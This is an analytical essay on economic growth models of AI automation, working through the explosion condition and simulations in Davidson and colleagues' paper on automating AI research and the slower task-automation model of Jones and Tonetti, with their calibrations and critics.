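*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (NBER Working Paper 35155, 2026) models how economic growth can fund more hardware for AI research, a feedback missing from the AI Futures Model and METR's simpler version. Tom Davidson wrote it with the economists Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek. In their model, AI improves software and chips, speeds up research in the rest of the economy, and produces goods that pay for more chips. In their best-known simulation, AI takes over all software research and 5% of the tasks everywhere else, and a singularity follows in about six years.

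The project began with a narrower question, the title of a talk by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2025): *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* The slides open with a claim by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, that it would be enough, because the automated engineers would then solve whatever stood in the way of automating everything else. With the paper's numbers, automating software research alone falls exactly on the line between steady growth and a singularity, so the outcome depends on the rest of the economy.

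### Four places where AI can work

The model has one sector that produces goods and three that do research. The equation for output is the usual one:

Y = A × K^α × (labour in production)^(1−α)

K is ordinary capital such as buildings and machines, and A is the general level of technology. The capital share α is 0.4, which leaves a labour share of 0.6. Labour in each sector combines people and AI:

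labour in a sector = L^(1−f) × Z^f

L is the number of people working there, f is the automated share of the sector's tasks, and Z is AI labour. This is the Cobb-Douglas case, σ = 1. AI labour is the product of software efficiency, S, and the stock of computing power, C:

Z = S × C

The economy spends a fixed share of its output on chips. How much computing power that money buys depends on hardware quality, H:

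dC/dt = (share of output spent on chips) × H × Y − (chips that wear out)

The three research sectors work on software (S), hardware quality (H) and general technology (A). Each has its own idea production function, with its own λ and β, and therefore its own returns to research (rS, rH and rA).

### What 1% more AI labour brings back

A singularity requires a 1% increase in AI labour to lead to a further increase of more than 1%, through all its effects on research and production.

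In software research, 1% more AI labour raises research effort by fS%, which eventually raises software efficiency by fS·rS%. Better software gets more work out of every chip, so AI labour rises by the same percentage. In hardware research, 1% more AI labour eventually raises hardware quality by fH·rH%, so the yearly chip budget buys that much more computing power. These two effects make up most of the technological feedback loop.

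The economic feedback loop works by raising output. AI does a share fY of the work in production, and labour's share of output is 0.6, so output at first rises by 0.6 × fY%. Some of the extra output is invested in buildings and machines, which raise output further, until the total gain is fY%. The chip budget rises in proportion to output. General research has a similar effect, raising A by fA·rA% and, once ordinary capital has caught up, output by fA·rA/(1−α)%.

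AI labour is a product of software and chips, and the stock of chips eventually follows hardware quality times output, so the four percentages simply add up. Growth is explosive if

fY + fS·rS + fH·rH + fA·rA/(1−α) > 1

With the paper's values, the terms are:

| Sector | Returns to research | AI labour gained from 1% more AI labour, if AI does every task in the sector |
|---|---|---|
| Production of goods and services | – | 1% |
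| Software research | about 1 | 1% |
| Hardware research | 5 | 5% |
| General research | 0.32 | 0.53% |

The formal argument in the slides uses a matrix instead of tracing effects this way. Each row holds the exponents that govern the growth of one technology, and the system explodes if the matrix has an eigenvalue above 1. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix scales a particular combination of its inputs, so it corresponds to the gain around the loop. The slides simplify the algebra by assuming that capital wears out completely each period, which ties the stocks of machines and chips directly to current output.

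Aghion and colleagues' condition, γ above 1, is the one-loop version of this test. Davidson and colleagues check that today's economy does not meet the condition without AI. They take capital's share in research as 0.1 and the exponent of diminishing returns as 3.4, which makes γ about 0.05. Each 1% gain in ideas therefore leads to a further gain of only 0.05%, so growth should be nowhere near explosive.

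### Why chips count for so much

Hardware research dominates the condition because rH is a little over 5. This value can be calculated from the work in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), whose main example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip. Doubling chip density takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. According to the American Economic Association's summary of that work, chip density grew at a constant 35% a year while research productivity, meaning growth per researcher, fell by 6.8% a year. For growth to stay constant, research effort must have grown at about the rate productivity fell, so rH is about 35/6.8.

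Moore's law supplies the most explosive term, even though it is a famous case of ideas getting harder to find. Research effort rose 18-fold over four decades, but each doubling of effort went with about five doublings of density, a 32-fold improvement. In the economy as a whole, where r is 0.32, a doubling of research effort raises technology by only 25%.

Economists usually use the second figure, and averaging can hide the first. In an appendix to the slides, the economy's technology is a weighted combination of several sectors' technologies, and its returns to research are the weighted average of theirs. If a sector with r = 5 had a weight of 5% and the rest of the economy had r = 0.32, the average would be 0.55. An economy that relied more on computing would therefore grow faster in the long run even if AI did none of the research.

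Davidson and colleagues looked for a decline in the returns over the history of Moore's law and found no sign of one. That is reassuring about the trend, but the estimate of 5 could still be wrong, because some of the progress in chips came from discoveries in other industries, and the count of semiconductor researchers leaves out the people who made them.

An r estimated from headcounts is also too high if computers were already doing some of the research, because counting only people understates how fast research effort grew. Chip designers, for example, have for decades used software to lay out and check circuits that nobody could draw by hand. Suppose computers did 20% of the tasks throughout (an illustrative figure) and their computing power grew by 35% a year. In the Cobb-Douglas case, total research effort then grew by 0.8 × 6.8 + 0.2 × 35 = 12.4% a year, and rH is 2.8 instead of 5.

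### Thirteen per cent of everything

If AI does the same share f of tasks in all four sectors, the condition becomes 7.53 × f > 1, so the threshold is about 13%. Automating 20% of tasks in hardware research alone is enough, since 5 × 0.2 = 1. Software research or production alone reaches exactly 1 only with complete automation. General research reaches only 0.53 even when fully automated, so it can never cause an explosion by itself.

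The 13% threshold is much more sensitive to some inputs than to others:

| Inputs | Share of tasks AI must do in every sector |
|---|---|
| The paper's values | 13% |
| rA = 0.6 (corrected for the falling average ability of researchers) | 12.5% |
| rS = 0.3 (software research limited by scarce experiments) | 15% |
| rH = 2.8 (computers already did a fifth of hardware research) | 19% |
| rH = 1 | 28% |

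The returns to software research, rS, determine whether software can explode on a fixed stock of chips. Their value is disputed, but dividing it by more than three moves the threshold here by less than two percentage points. Returns in hardware matter far more, and researchers have studied them much less in connection with AI.

*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a plain-language summary by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, says that automating a task in hardware research contributes about ten times as much to explosive growth as automating one in final goods production. The condition above gives a ratio of five. Ten is close to the ratio between hardware research and general research, which is 9.4.

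Growth also rises steeply before the threshold. With a growing population and some automation in every sector, the long-run growth rate of output is proportional to (1 − f)/(1 − 7.53f), where f is the automated share of tasks. Automating 5% of tasks multiplies the growth rate by 1.5, automating 10% by 3.6 and automating 13% by about 40. Davidson and colleagues say growth doubles at 8% (this formula gives 7%). Nobody can measure the automated share of the whole economy to within two or three percentage points, and an error of that size in f could change the forecast from an ordinary boom to a singularity.

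The condition also helps to explain a disagreement between models. Trammell and Korinek concluded that automating production raises growth dramatically, while automating research alone may not. In this model, automating all three kinds of research gives 6.5, far above the threshold, even without automating production. If general research were the only kind, the result would be 0.53, in line with their caution. Hardware research pushes the result above the threshold because it has much higher returns and because AI researchers run on the hardware it improves.

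Production alone only reaches the threshold, yet in an earlier Forethought paper, Davidson and colleagues gave an 80% chance that AI could sustain accelerating progress just by producing more chips, compared with 65% for better chip technology and 50% for software. These figures conflict with the condition less than they seem to. An economy exactly at the threshold grows exponentially, and any further technological progress, even by human researchers, keeps raising its growth rate, though not to infinity on a finite date.

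### Tractors and other objections to a low threshold

Davidson and colleagues ask why, if the threshold is 13%, automating agriculture wasn't enough. Tractors produced more food, which supported more people, who designed better tractors. They offer three possible answers. It may have been enough, because an economy can be on an explosive path and still look ordinary for a very long time. Diminishing returns may have been too strong, as they are in most research outside hardware and software. Or something the model leaves out may have got in the way.

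The first answer makes the condition hard to test, because Davidson and colleagues accept that an economy just above the threshold may take many decades to reach its singularity. A century of steady 2% growth could therefore occur either slightly above the threshold or below it. The second answer is better because it identifies a measurable difference, but chip design seems a harder case for it than farming. Chip design has high returns and has used computers for decades. If those computers did more than a fifth of the tasks, the published condition implies that chip progress should already have been explosive. Instead, density grew at a constant rate while the number of researchers rose 18-fold. Either computers did less than a fifth of the tasks, or rH is too high, or σ is below 1.

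The slides list possible bottlenecks: computing power may limit software research, software may limit hardware, and energy or data may limit everything. Davidson and colleagues answer the first by repeating the argument that more efficient software allows more experiments, but this argument fails if experiments must grow with the largest models. They also cite a study by the economists Sangmin Aum and Yongseok Shin, which found that software and labour are substitutes. The study covers ordinary software across the economy, so it is only weak evidence about AI research.

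A shortage of experiments is less of an obstacle to explosive growth when the stock of chips can grow. Suppose two-thirds of software research effort comes from compute for experiments, as OpenAI's budget suggests, and that doubling labour and compute together doubles software once. With a fixed stock of chips, these assumptions rule out an explosion. But in a growing economy, 1% more chips supports both more experiments and more AI researchers, and software eventually improves by 1.5%. AI labour then rises by 2.5%, so an explosion requires the other sectors to produce only 0.4% more chips for each 1% increase in AI labour. Automating about 6% of their tasks is enough, so the best-known simulation, which automates 5%, would fall just short.

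### Five automation shocks

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* estimates the time to a singularity by simulating an automation shock. On the first day, AI takes over a given share of the tasks in each sector, and that share then stays fixed. The time to the singularity is counted from that day, not from 2026. The table also gives the sum on the left side of the explosion condition.

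| Automation shock | Sum (must exceed 1) | Years to the singularity |
|---|---|---|
| All of software research, 5% elsewhere | 1.33 | about 6 |
| 80% of software research, 5% elsewhere | 1.13 | about 16 |
| 15% in every sector | 1.13 | about 16 |
| 20% in every sector | 1.51 | about 9 |
| Everything | 7.53 | about 1 |

(The paper's running text swaps the dates for 15% and 20%. The figure's caption has them the right way round, since automating more tasks in every sector can't delay the singularity.)

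A higher sum means a stronger loop but, as with Yudkowsky's reactor, not necessarily a faster one. Automating 20% of every sector gives a stronger loop than automating all of software research and 5% of the rest, but it takes three years longer to reach a singularity. Software was improving much faster than anything else in the model before the shock, so a loop that runs mainly through software gets going sooner.

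The last fifth of software research is worth ten years. With software research fully automated and rS = 1, the two effects of better software on its own growth cancel exactly, and

growth rate of S is proportional to C^λ

Software never slows down, and any increase in the stock of chips speeds it up. If people keep 20% of the tasks, this changes to

growth rate of S is proportional to (C^0.8 × S^(−0.2))^λ

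Each tenfold improvement in software now requires almost 80% more chips just to keep the pace from falling, so hardware growth limits software progress.

The 5% elsewhere supplies the growth in chips, and most of its effect comes from hardware research. The sum exceeds 1 by 0.33, of which hardware research contributes 0.25, production 0.05 and general research 0.03. So the economic feedback loop, which the forecasting models leave out, accounts for only about 6% of the 1.33 total. If AI did no work in production or general research, the sum would still be 1.25.

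The result therefore also requires a fairly high rS. With 5% automation elsewhere, the condition fails if rS is below 0.67, a value within the range of every estimate reviewed earlier. The 2025 slides used 0.825, based on the chess program Stockfish, and about 1.3 for other software. If rS were 0.5, AI would have to do almost 8% of the tasks in the other sectors for the singularity to occur.

### What sets the dates

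Software efficiency initially grows at a continuous rate of 110% a year, which means it triples annually. Davidson and colleagues base this rate on the finding that the computing power needed to train a model to a given level has fallen by about two-thirds a year since 2012. This rate is close to Ho and Whitfill's figure and slower than the fivefold yearly gain in Kwa's model.

This starting point is cautious in one respect, because the automated researchers begin at roughly the pace people had already achieved. In Davidson and Houlden's software-only simulation, they began with an immediate eightfold speed-up. A similar jump in this model would make the dates earlier.

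The model sets no limit on how efficient software can become. Even at a constant growth rate of 110%, software would become more than 700 times as efficient in six years, and in the simulation it improves faster. GATE and the Full Takeoff Model, by contrast, limit both software and hardware. A singularity in this model requires both to stay as improvable as ever.

Investment affects the date of the singularity because it determines how quickly a richer economy adds to its stock of chips, though it does not appear in the explosion condition. The calibration implies investment rates of 41% and 25% of output. The five largest cloud companies' estimated investment in 2026 is less than 1% of world output, so spending even the lower of these shares on chips would be far more than they invest now. GATE's planner invests on that scale only because it is certain that full automation is coming. In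 this model the investment rates are fixed, so they don't depend on anyone deciding that AI is worth the money.

The model also makes it too easy for the economy to get more chips. Davidson and colleagues list the time needed to build things and the cost of expanding quickly among the features they leave out. As growth approaches the singularity, the model's stock of chips doubles in months and then in weeks, with no rise in the price per chip.

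Ord's analysis of generation times is especially relevant to hardware. One trip around a feedback loop can take seconds for changes to the tools around an AI model, months for a better training run, or decades for a successor to EUV lithography, the process that prints the finest patterns on today's chips. The value of 5 for rH describes how much a doubling of research effort eventually achieves, not how long that takes. If designing and producing a new generation of chips takes two years, only three generations fit into six. This delay makes little difference while chips are improving at their usual pace, but it matters a great deal in the last year or two before the singularity, when the model depends on new designs arriving faster than anyone could equip a factory to make them.

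Ord also shows how to add such a delay to the equations by making today's progress depend on the level of technology some fixed time ago instead of its level now, which makes the singularity disappear.

The predicted dates may hold even if growth never becomes infinite, because the simulation doesn't run that far. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues record a singularity when growth passes 200% a year. This is a sensible rule, since a computer can't calculate an infinite value and growth at that rate would already be unlike anything in history. But infinity may still be years away at that point. In the single-equation model at the start, the remaining time would be 1/(2ε) years, which is six months if ε is 1 but five years if ε is 0.1. The six-year result is therefore best understood as the time it takes growth to reach 200% a year.

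The least realistic assumption is that automation happens in a single step. AI would probably do most of software research for some time before it did all of it, and progress during that period would use up some of the easier ideas. The six years also begin where the process that the forecasting models study ends, at least for software. Adding the Full Takeoff Model's median of three years to the six would be a mistake, though, because by the end of those three years AI can do every cognitive task, while the six years begin with AI doing only software research and a twentieth of everything else.

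The model's speeds are inputs, and the paper's Appendix C contains a slower calibration. If every process in the model ran at half the speed, including investment and the wearing out of machines, the six years would become twelve and every other time would also double, but the 13% threshold would not change. The thresholds depend on the returns to research and the automated shares, while the timing also depends on the initial speeds.

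### Automation has to keep up

All of these results use σ = 1. Davidson and colleagues believe bottlenecks are important in the economics of AI, and call the slowdown that weak links cause "endogenous dampening", citing Jones and Tonetti.

We can see the dampening by comparing how much AI and people each contribute to research effort. An input's contribution here is the percentage by which effort rises when that input rises by 1%. With AI labour and human labour each spread evenly over their own tasks,

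people's contribution / AI's contribution = [ (1−f)/f × (Z/L)^(1−σ) ]^(1/σ)

Z/L is AI labour per human. When σ = 1, it drops out of the equation, so AI's contribution equals f no matter how much AI labour there is. The automated shares can therefore appear as fixed numbers in the explosion condition.

With σ = 0.3, they can't. Suppose AI does half of the tasks, and AI and people begin with equal amounts of labour, so that each contributes 50%. If AI labour per human then grows tenfold and f stays at one half, AI's contribution falls to about 0.5%. This growth in the AI workforce takes an economy from well above the threshold to far below it.

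Automating more tasks offsets the loss. AI's contribution holds steady if the expression in square brackets does. This requires the ratio of non-automated to automated tasks, (1−f)/f, to fall at least (1−σ) times as fast as AI labour per human grows. When this condition is met, the economy behaves like the Cobb-Douglas version, with AI's contribution in each sector replacing f. The contributions must also be large enough to satisfy the explosion condition, so fast automation of a tiny part of the economy doesn't guarantee an explosion.

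Suppose AI labour per human doubles every year, starting from an economy in which AI does half of the tasks:

| σ between tasks | Required yearly fall in the ratio of non-automated to automated tasks | Share of tasks AI must do after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 50% |
| 0.9 | 7% | 67% |
| 0.67 | 21% | 91% |
| 0.5 | 29% | 97% |
| 0.3 | 38% | 99.2% |

Weak links therefore do not rule out a singularity, but they make it depend on how quickly AI learns to do the remaining tasks rather than on how much it can already do. Even at σ = 0.3, the required pace doesn't look impossible for the first few years, but after ten years it would leave people with less than 1% of the tasks.

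A singularity still requires full automation in the end. AI labour per human goes to infinity at the singularity, so with σ below 1 the ratio of non-automated to automated tasks must reach zero by then. The faster AI labour per human grows, the faster this ratio must fall. At σ = 0.3, it must fall by 38% a month once AI labour per human doubles every month.

The six-year simulation does not meet this requirement, because the automated share outside software stays at 5% throughout. With σ = 1, a millionfold increase in AI labour doubles research effort in a sector where AI does 5% of the tasks. With σ = 0.3, unlimited AI labour raises it by at most 8%, even if people move to the remaining tasks. Hardware research and production would hardly speed up, and the feedback loop that carries the economy past the threshold would gradually stop. Software could keep improving very fast, since AI does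 all of that research, and its growth rate would rise as people kept adding chips, but this would barely affect output.

Recent figures from AI companies give a rough idea of how fast automation can proceed when it is going well. The share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI does with little supervision rose from 1% to 26% in five months, which implies that the ratio of other work to AI's work fell about 35-fold. If AI labour per human grew 100-fold over a similar period, as the share of OpenAI's research compute running coding agents did, the ratio would have had to fall 25-fold with σ = 0.3. So automation inside a leading laboratory may have been about fast enough for a few months.

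The comparison mixes two companies and two definitions, and work that AI does under supervision differs from tasks that no longer need a person. It also covers only the easiest part of automation. Going from 1% to 26% cuts the ratio 35-fold by handing a quarter of the work to AI. The next 35-fold cut would take AI from 26% to 92%, and the one after that to 99.8%, which would require AI to do nearly everything that people now find hard to delegate.

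The model does not explain where such automation would come from. Its automated shares change only when the modeller changes them, and Davidson and colleagues list automation that depends on AI progress as another missing feature. Tadepalli's model includes it, but only for software research. Automation in the wider economy also depends on robots, regulation and firms' willingness to reorganize, and cheap AI labour does not necessarily speed up any of these. Cunningham and colleagues list two useful measurements that nobody has made. One is whether acceleration can sustain itself once economic feedback is included, and the other is how much research yields when effort jumps far above its historical path. The second matters for all three values of r in the condition, since each comes from decades in which research effort grew by a few per cent a year.

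## Jones and Tonetti: growth held back by tasks that resist automation

The leading slow result comes from *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026). Unlike the six-year simulation, its model uses σ = 0.3 and has firms choose to automate a task once a machine can do it more cheaply than a person. If AI continues the pattern of past automation, US growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. If the whole economy starts to behave like the computer industry, income becomes infinite before 2060, provided that machines can eventually do every essential task.

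These figures come from the draft of 29 March 2026. Jones has since shown newer runs, which are somewhat faster.

### When a machine takes over a task

Output depends on a fixed set of tasks, and either people or machines can do each one:

output of a task = (machines' productivity × machines) + (people's productivity × people)

Within a task, people and machines are perfect substitutes, so the cheaper one does all the work. The elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is below 1, so every task is essential. Machines improve faster than people and gradually take over more tasks.

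A firm switches from a person to a machine when the two cost the same for a task, so the switch itself saves nothing. The gain comes later, because productivity on the task now grows at the machine's pace. If machines' productivity grows 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's, the machine's productivity relative to a person's doubles in about twenty years.

Jones and Tonetti use this to explain growth in total factor productivity, which is the part of output growth that extra workers and machines don't account for:

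productivity growth = baseline + capital's share of income × (machines' improvement − people's improvement)

The baseline combines people getting better at their tasks with every other source of growth, such as better products. For American private business since 1950, productivity growth in per cent a year is roughly 1.2 = −0.1 + 0.35 × 3.6, where −0.1 is the baseline. Nearly all of the growth therefore comes from machines improving faster than people.

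Jones and Tonetti calculate that if firms had automated no new tasks after 1950, productivity growth up to 2023 would have been 87% lower. Machines would have kept improving, but only at tasks whose output was already plentiful, and capital's share of income would have fallen to almost nothing.

### A key assumption and a heroic measurement

Jones and Tonetti's key assumption is that the tasks firms automate next use at least as much labour as the average remaining task. They defend it with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people tend to be easy for machines. Evolution made people good at walking and handling objects, but not at inverting matrices. Calculation was therefore slow and expensive for people to do, and machines took it over early. The argument is plausible, but nobody has tested it with data on individual tasks.

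The heroic measurement is the share of tasks that machines do. Government statistics don't record it, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far firms had automated each one in different years. The averages for private business are 33% in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. The automation rate θ is therefore about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. (The paper writes x for θ.)

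The list includes only tasks that people already did decades ago and that firms still need today. Work such as repairing computers counts only as a new way of doing an old task. This makes the figures comparable over time, but the 81% covers only these older tasks, so it doesn't mean that only 19% of today's work is left for people.

The result depends heavily on θ. Labour's effective productivity grew by 2.3% a year. Concentrating people on fewer tasks explains θ/(1−σ) = 1.7/0.7, or about 2.4 points of that, which leaves the baseline of −0.1. If ChatGPT overstated θ by a factor of two, the explanation largely collapses:

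| Inputs, private business | Baseline growth, at most | Machines' lead over people, at least | Productivity growth lost by freezing automation in 1950, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.3 | −0.1% a year | 3.6 points a year | 87% |
| σ = 0.1 | 0.4% | 2.2 points | 57% |
| σ = 0.5 | −0.9% | 6.2 points | 134% |
| σ = 0.3, θ halved | 1.1% | 0.1 points | not given |

(A loss above 100% means that productivity would have fallen.)

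In a January draft, Jones and Tonetti called their use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in their results. They plan to repeat the exercise many times and calculate margins of error. Repetition would show how consistent ChatGPT's estimates are, but consistent estimates can still be off by a factor of two, so they also need checking against firms' records.

### The evidence for σ = 0.3

Jones and Tonetti offer two kinds of evidence that σ between tasks is below 1. The first is the large literature on how easily firms substitute capital for labour. They cite a survey with an average estimate of 0.3 and recent studies with estimates between 0.4 and 0.7. In their model, these figures are upper limits on σ because firms can respond to higher wages both by shifting spending between tasks and by automating some of them, and the estimates include both responses.

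The second is the share of income that American business pays for computers. It rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the internet boom of the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0%, even though computing power had become far cheaper and more plentiful. If computers could easily replace other inputs, firms should have spent a growing share on them.

This is good evidence that σ is below 1, but it gives little indication of how far below. Suppose computing had become 100 times cheaper relative to everything else since 2000 (an illustrative figure), and computers had kept doing the same tasks. A σ of 0.9 would have cut their share from 4.3% to 2.7%, close to what happened. A σ of 0.3 would have cut it to 0.2%, so that value fits only if computers also took over many new tasks. They probably did, though nobody knows how many.

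### Infinitely good at some tasks

Jones's essay *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) points out that a desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as a computer had in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times as productive. The computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

A short derivation shows how much weak links limit the gains. Divide all tasks into those that AI makes infinitely productive, which account for a share s of total costs, and the rest. With σ below 1,

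output^(−m) = (contribution of AI's tasks) + (contribution of the rest), where m = (1−σ)/σ

Each contribution is that group's output raised to the same negative power and multiplied by a constant. At the start, AI's tasks make up a share s of the sum, and the rest make up 1−s. As the output of AI's tasks goes to infinity, their contribution goes to zero, so the sum falls to 1−s of what it was. Undoing the power gives

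new output / old output = (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software is about 2% of the US economy. For cognitive work, Jones and Tonetti use a share of one third, which is half of labour's two-thirds share of income.

| σ between tasks | Output multiplied by, if software is infinitely productive | Output multiplied by, if cognitive work is |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.009 | 1.19 |
| 0.5 | 1.02 | 1.5 |
| 0.75 | 1.06 | 3.4 |
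| 0.9 | 1.20 | 38 |

So at σ = 0.3, infinitely productive software makes the economy less than 1% richer, and infinitely productive cognitive work makes it 19% richer. (The March draft rounds the second figure to 18%. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), which summarizes the published version of Jones's essay, gives 19% but describes the automated work as half of all inputs. For half of all inputs, the formula gives 35%.)

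The formula holds everything outside the automated tasks fixed, including the number of people doing the remaining tasks. But if AI did all cognitive work, the people who used to do it would look for other jobs. If they moved into the remaining human tasks and were as productive there as the people already doing them, output would rise by 48% at σ = 0.3, even without new machines. Since people can't change occupations quickly, 19% is a reasonable guide to the immediate effect but underestimates the eventual one.

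The formula also leaves out new ideas. AI that does all cognitive work would do a lot of research, which could make the remaining tasks cheaper too.

Because of weak links, damage can also lower output much more than improvement can raise it. Jones warns in his essay that weak links may therefore delay the benefits of AI while bringing its risks forward, since a criminal with a powerful AI needs to break only one link, such as the financial system. As a rough illustration, in the equation above with σ = 0.3, unlimited software adds 0.9% to output, but losing 90% of software's output, with no way to work around the loss, would cut total output in half.

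### Ideas that automate and automation that finds ideas

To study growth over time, Jones and Tonetti add an idea production function:

dQ/dt = constant × R × Q^(−2)

Q is the stock of ideas and R is research spending, a fixed share of output. In the notation of earlier sections, λ = 1 and β = 3, so r = 1/3, which is close to the usual figure for the US economy. Research uses the same mix of people and machines as production, so automating one also automates the other.

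New ideas improve machines much more than they improve people. In the calibration based on private business, 1% more ideas makes machines about 4% more productive at their tasks and people 0.5% more productive at theirs. In the calibration based on the computer industry, the gain for machines is about 10%. The gains to machines and people determine which tasks are worth automating. More ideas therefore lead to better machines and more automated tasks, which raise output and research spending, and that spending produces more ideas.

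As in Aghion and colleagues' model, which this one extends, growth explodes if the gain around the loop is above 1. Jones and Tonetti call this gain Φ:

Φ = r × (people's gain + s/(1−s) × machines' gain)

Here s is capital's long-run share of income, about 36%. The formula applies if people's share of tasks shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. Φ is 0.95 for private business and 2.06 for computers.

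With Φ at 0.95 and population growing by 1% a year, the slow calibration eventually reaches growth of 19% a year. It takes so long to get there that Jones and Tonetti can still report 2.5% in 2075. A value this close to 1 also makes the long run very sensitive to the inputs. They give a shortcut for estimating Φ from data:

Φ ≈ (people's improvement + θ/(1−σ)) / output growth

For private business, Φ is (0.5 + 1.7/0.7)/3, or about 1. Halving θ lowers Φ to about 0.6, and long-run growth is then only 1.3% a year, slower than today. Raising σ to 0.5 increases Φ to 1.3, so the economy explodes, but the explosion is about 170 years away by the usual formula for the date of a singularity, with growth starting at 2% a year. The values of σ and θ therefore strongly affect whether this economy ever explodes, but have much less effect on the next few decades.

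### Past patterns or computers everywhere

Both calibrations use σ = 0.3 and start in 2020.

| | Past patterns continue | The whole economy behaves like the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' lead over people | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Growth at the start | 2% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% by 2075 | above 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Infinite income | not for a very long time, if ever | before 2060, unless some tasks always need people |

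In the slow calibration, average income in 2060 is 13% higher than if growth had stayed at its initial rate. Part of this small gain may not come from the loop. To match the past, Jones and Tonetti need a drag of 0.6% a year from other sources, and they let it fade slowly to zero. Removing the drag would add 0.6 percentage points to growth, about as much as the entire rise from 2% to 2.5%. How much of the acceleration comes from automation depends on how quickly the drag fades, and they have no evidence on how quickly that happens.

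The fast calibration is less of a forecast than its dates suggest, because its economy is already growing by 4.2% a year in 2020, about twice the actual trend. If machines everywhere began in 2027 to improve like computers, the explosion would come about forty years later, in the 2060s. That interval is more useful than the dates. Jones and Tonetti's one-equation approximation, which ignores the time needed to overcome the weak links, gives 23 years for the same Φ and starting growth rate.

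The numbers have changed with each draft. In January, machines' lead over people was at least 5 points a year in every industry, compared with 3 points in March. Jones raised the fast calibration's starting growth rate to 4.7% in the May slides for *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). As of July, growth in that calibration reached 13% by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), which also gives σ as 0.2. A lower σ would normally slow growth in this model, so other inputs must have changed too. The slow calibration has stayed much the same.

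### Three endings

The long-run outcome depends on the hardest tasks, and the historical data contain no information about them. Jones and Tonetti therefore run each calibration with three long-run scenarios.

If machines can eventually do every task, people's slow improvement no longer limits output. Growth explodes, and capital's share of income rises to 100%. In *Past Automation and Future AI*, Balsinde (2026) summarizes a talk on an earlier draft and says income would become infinite in about two centuries in this case.

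If 3% of tasks always need a person, machines become so productive at the other 97% that only the human tasks limit output. Growth accelerates for decades, then falls back towards 0.5% a year, the rate at which people get better at their work. Workers end up with almost all income because only their labor is still scarce.

In the third ending, which Jones and Tonetti use as their baseline, people's share of tasks shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. Capital's share of income settles at about 36%, close to its recent level. Growth rises towards a high but finite rate in the slow calibration and explodes in the fast one. Automation can therefore cause a singularity while workers still receive most of the income, because the few tasks left to them are so valuable.

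In the slow calibration, the three paths are indistinguishable for about 75 years. They differ only in how well machines can do the last few per cent of tasks, and firms in 2030 or 2050 are still automating much easier ones. People did 19% of tasks in 2023. If machines took over 1.7% of those each year, with the rate applied to whatever remained, people's share would take about 110 years to fall to 3%. Automation speeds up over time, so the paths separate before then. At the computer industry's rate of about 4% a year, the same fall would take less than fifty years.

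The model is hard to test because growth accelerates so slowly. In an interview published by McDowell (2026), Jones says the acceleration is so gradual that it doesn't show up for perhaps 75 years. Decades of ordinary growth would therefore be consistent with a later explosion, a permanent slowdown or anything in between.

### Could AI automate tasks much faster?

Bayesian Investor's main objection is that Jones and Tonetti underestimate the speed of automation. Their examples of work that might resist automation for decades include helping a confused patient with dementia through the night, rewiring an old building and running a kindergarten class. Bayesian Investor expects AI to outperform people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks economic growth requires, mainly because robots will soon be able to learn general-purpose work. In that case, growth would reach at least 30% a year by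 2040. The industry data behind the model end between 2017 and 2023, so they couldn't show such a change even if it had begun.

This forecast is far outside the historical record. For machines to take over nine-tenths of the remaining human tasks between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030, the share of tasks done by people would have to fall by about 44% a year. In the computer industry, the fastest to automate of those Jones and Tonetti studied, it fell by about 4% a year.

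Anthropic's research and development has changed at something like the required speed. Between March and August 2026, the share of work that still needed closer human involvement fell at a rate of about 50% a year. But that work happens on computers, at a company with strong incentives to automate it and the expertise to do so. Bayesian Investor argues that robots now need little more than ordinary hardware engineering plus more computing power and data. The evidence for this is mostly progress on cognitive benchmarks and a few demonstrations of robot dexterity, which is weak evidence that robots could replace electricians and nurses within four years.

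Jones and Tonetti's fast calibration partly answers the objection, since it applies the computer industry's rate of improvement to everything. But a critic who expects AI to be faster than any previous machine will not accept computers as the upper limit. Jones is less committed to a slow outcome than the slow calibration might suggest. In the McDowell interview, he saw no reason why growth could not become significantly faster within 25 years. He also warns in his slides that physical work can take longer than expected to automate. Self-driving cars were still spreading more than twenty years after the robot car races that DARPA, the US defence research agency, held in the mid-2000s.

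The two calibrations share the same σ, but changing how fast machines improve changes the result from 2.5% growth in 2075 to infinite income before 2060. This seems to contradict Bayesian Investor's further claim that Jones's slow growth comes almost entirely from σ rather than from the pace of automation.

### Working around the missing tasks

Firms don't have to automate a difficult task if they can reorganize production to do without it. Shipping containers, for example, eliminated most of the work of loading loose cargo by hand, without robots that could stack sacks and barrels in a ship's hold as dockworkers did.

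Jones and Tonetti allow for some of this. Their tasks are broad, such as tilling the soil, and firms can invent new procedures for them, moving from hand tools to an ox and plough to a satellite-guided tractor. In the equations, a new procedure is the same as an improvement in the machines or people doing the task. They also tried a version in which new products bring new tasks, and it made many of the same predictions. On this view, the container was a new procedure for moving goods, and historical estimates of σ and θ already include its effects.

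That is a fair answer for reorganization at its past pace. But reorganization might speed up if one scarce human task were holding back a hugely productive economy, because the reward for getting around that task would be far larger than any in the data. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, makes a related criticism of the January draft. In the model, each new idea improves machines by the same proportion at every task, but real inventors would concentrate on the tasks holding back the rest of the economy.

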